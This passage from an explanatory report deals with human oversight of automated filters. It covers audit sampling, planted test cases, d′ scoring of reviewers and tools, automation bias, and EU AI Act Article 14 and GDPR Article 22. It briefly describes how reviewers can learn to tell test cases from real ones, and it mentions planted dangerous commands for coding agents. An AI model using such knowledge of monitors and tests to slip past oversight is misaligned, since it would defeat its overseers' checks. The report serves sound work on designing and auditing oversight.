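A second automated check can also search the cleared events. Suppose it catches 60% of the first filter's misses and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. It would flag about 99 of the 9,891 cleared events, and on average one in 330 of those flagged would be harmful, compared with one in 20,000 in a random sample. The 60% is plausible only if the second check uses different evidence from the first. Gan and Gan point out that a person and another model can make the same mistake if both consult the same faulty source. In the TanStack attack, the useful extra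 evidence was the release jobs' failed tests. At NCSA, users and other outside sources told the SOC about attacks that had raised no relevant network alert.

### Planted cases

An organization can also test its defences with planted cases, which are harmful-looking events that it creates and inserts. The same 3/n rule then applies directly to the miss rate. If a filter catches all 60 planted cases, it probably misses fewer than 5% of cases like them. In the example, a team would need about 59,000 random audits that all find no harm to reach the same conclusion, because real harmful events are so rare.

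Planted cases can test the filter and the reviewers together if they enter before the filter, or the reviewers alone if they enter after it. The second test can show whether the reviewers would catch what the filter misses.

Airport security uses a version of this called threat image projection. As the EDPS describes it, software adds realistic but fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments. The screener must respond as if the threat were real and immediately learns whether they caught it. The results also help the organization tailor each screener's training.

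#### Do they keep people alert?

The EDPS credits threat image projection with preventing complacency, but gives no supporting measurements. In laboratory tests, Wolfe's group found that brief periods of frequent targets raised detection, but the extra false alarms suggest that searchers became more willing to report a threat rather than better at recognizing one.

A few planted cases may not be enough to have this effect. Evans and her co-authors added cancer cases to a clinic's normal work, and radiologists missed 30% of them. The study was designed to measure performance rather than improve it, but it shows that people can still miss many planted cases when harm remains rare overall.

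A reviewer who reads what a blocking filter leaves behind sees, on average, half a harmful event in 9,891 events. Raising the harmful share to 10% would take about 1,100 planted cases and more than nine extra hours of reading, and people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment still missed 19% of targets at that rate. In a queue of flagged events, where one in 12 is harmful, planted cases are needed more to measure reviewers' performance than to keep them alert.

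#### What can go wrong

Gan and Gan point out that planted errors test only whether people can detect the kinds of error that were planted. A screener who finds every planted knife may still miss an unfamiliar explosive. Planted errors can also be too easy to catch, as the planted misses in Microsoft's phishing trial may have been.

Reviewers may also learn to spot signs that a case is a test rather than signs of a threat. If inserted images have slightly sharper edges, or test alerts always come from the same account, scores can rise while detection of real threats stays the same. A sudden drop in scores after the team changes how it makes the test cases would suggest this problem. Frequent drills could also lead a reviewer to mistake a real attack for another test and respond slowly.

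Planted cases must not cause harm. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment never ran. A SOC would likewise have to make sure a test alert couldn't disconnect a real computer, and keep test alerts out of the records it uses to estimate how common attacks are.

### Scoring people and the filter on the same cases

When a team catches most planted cases with a tool's help, the success may be due to the people, the tool or both. Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers without the tool, the tool alone, and reviewers with the tool, on new cases for which independent experts have settled the correct answers. The test needs clean cases too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise seem perfect.

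They compare the results using the sensitivity index d′. As before, the squares of d′ for people and the tool add up if the two contribute independent information and people make full use of both. The first three rows below follow from one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, and the last is a hypothetical test result. All assume false alarms on 5% of clean cases.

| | Errors detected | d′ | d′² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
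| **People alone** | 50.0% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| **Tool alone** | 80.4% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| **Both, with full use of the tool** | 91.1% | 2.99 | 8.96 |
| **Both, as tested** | 85.0% | 2.68 | 7.19 |

The tested team does better than the people or the tool alone, but the tool has added only 4.48 to the people's score (7.19 − 2.71) when it could have added 6.25. Reviewers may be accepting the tool's mistakes or ignoring some of its good advice, or its advice may duplicate what they already know. If the tool gives only a pass or fail instead of a graded score, that can also explain part of the shortfall.

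The test has to be fairly large. With 100 harmful and 100 clean cases, d′ for the people alone has a standard error of about 0.25, so the shortfall in this example could easily be due to chance. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

Retesting the tool on cases from current work can also reveal a failure that has set off no alarm. If its d′ falls, the work may have changed in ways the tool can't handle.

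### Signs of rubber-stamping

Frequent agreement with a filter is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that reviewers are approving its verdicts without checking them. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred too readily, or the recommendations may usually have been right.

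Comparing how often reviewers accept the machine's correct and incorrect verdicts helps show whether they are still making their own judgments. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts accepted 86% of its correct all-clears and 46% of its wrong ones. They missed far too many threats, but they were still judging the emails. If they had accepted 84% of the wrong all-clears, their review would have added almost nothing.

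Logs can provide other clues. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. Approving a long code change in two seconds is suspicious, as is approving it without opening the file. But Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. Investigators usually need many decisions, and people may disagree about the right answer to some of them, such as whether a hiring process was fair.

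A reviewer may also recognize a mistake but be unable to act on it. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much help they received. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debt notices automatically, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices rather than their accuracy. More training in spotting errors would not have fixed either problem.

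People who exercise independent judgment can still pursue the wrong goal. The EDPS cites a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

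EU law will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education, credit scoring and public services. Most filters for security alerts or coding agents' commands probably fall outside this category. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

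These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

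Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias, but they see a considerable risk that providers will meet it with a simple notice. That would probably achieve little, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law's demand for *effective* oversight should require measures that make the bias less likely.

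Many of those measures are outside the provider's control. The organization that uses the system sets the reviewer's workload and deadlines, but Article 14 makes the provider responsible for raising awareness of automation bias. Another article requires the organization to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and hold both parties responsible. They also caution that warnings about the machine could make people reject too many of its correct outputs.

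Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review each output, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. This is a form of what the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. In its view, two people who judge at the same time without knowing each other's answers are less open to bias than a second person who reviews the first one's decision.

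### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It can cover software that refuses a loan or rejects a job application, but it doesn't cover an agent's request to delete a test file.

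The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how the company had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), rejected the idea that this put the score outside Article 22. It reasoned in three steps:

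1. A "decision" can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing.
3. The score affected the woman significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score itself was therefore an automated decision when it played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. The German court had worried that under any other reading, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information.

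The ruling doesn't make every score an automated decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling depended on the factual finding about how banks used the scores. Article 22 also has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

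#### People whom the filter rejects

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. Software rejects 800, and a recruiter carefully reads the other 200. The recruiter's review is real, but it doesn't cover the 800 applications the software rejected. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify this problem in multi-stage systems. Human involvement may be adequate in general even though some people's cases are handled only by software, and an early automated step can rule out an outcome before a person gets involved. They doubt that courts or regulators will be able to find clear and consistent rules for many such systems.

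Outright rejection by the software is one of the easier cases to classify as an automated decision. The CJEU points to the GDPR's own examples of such decisions, which include online recruitment without human intervention. Software described as a ranking tool may also be making automated decisions if the recruiter reads the top 200 applications and never reaches the rest.

For the 200 that the recruiter reads, much depends on how strongly the recruiter relies on the score. Override rates and tests with planted wrong scores could therefore become legal evidence as well as help improve the process. The EDPS, whose paper does not offer legal interpretation, recommends that organizations be cautious and treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

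Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't guarantee that a human really makes the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court in SCHUFA looked at the whole process that led to the loan decision, while the AI Act addresses the choices of the companies that build and use the system. A well-designed override button and a warning about automation bias don't make a decision human if the score still determines the result.

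The employer can do more for the 800 rejected applicants by telling them that software made the decision and letting them appeal to someone with the authority to reverse it. Ideally, that person should read the application before seeing the score. Random audits are also much more useful here than in the search for rare attacks, because wrongful rejections may be fairly common. If 5% of the rejected applicants deserved a closer look, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The employer could then correct the filter, but the other 740 would still need a way to appeal.
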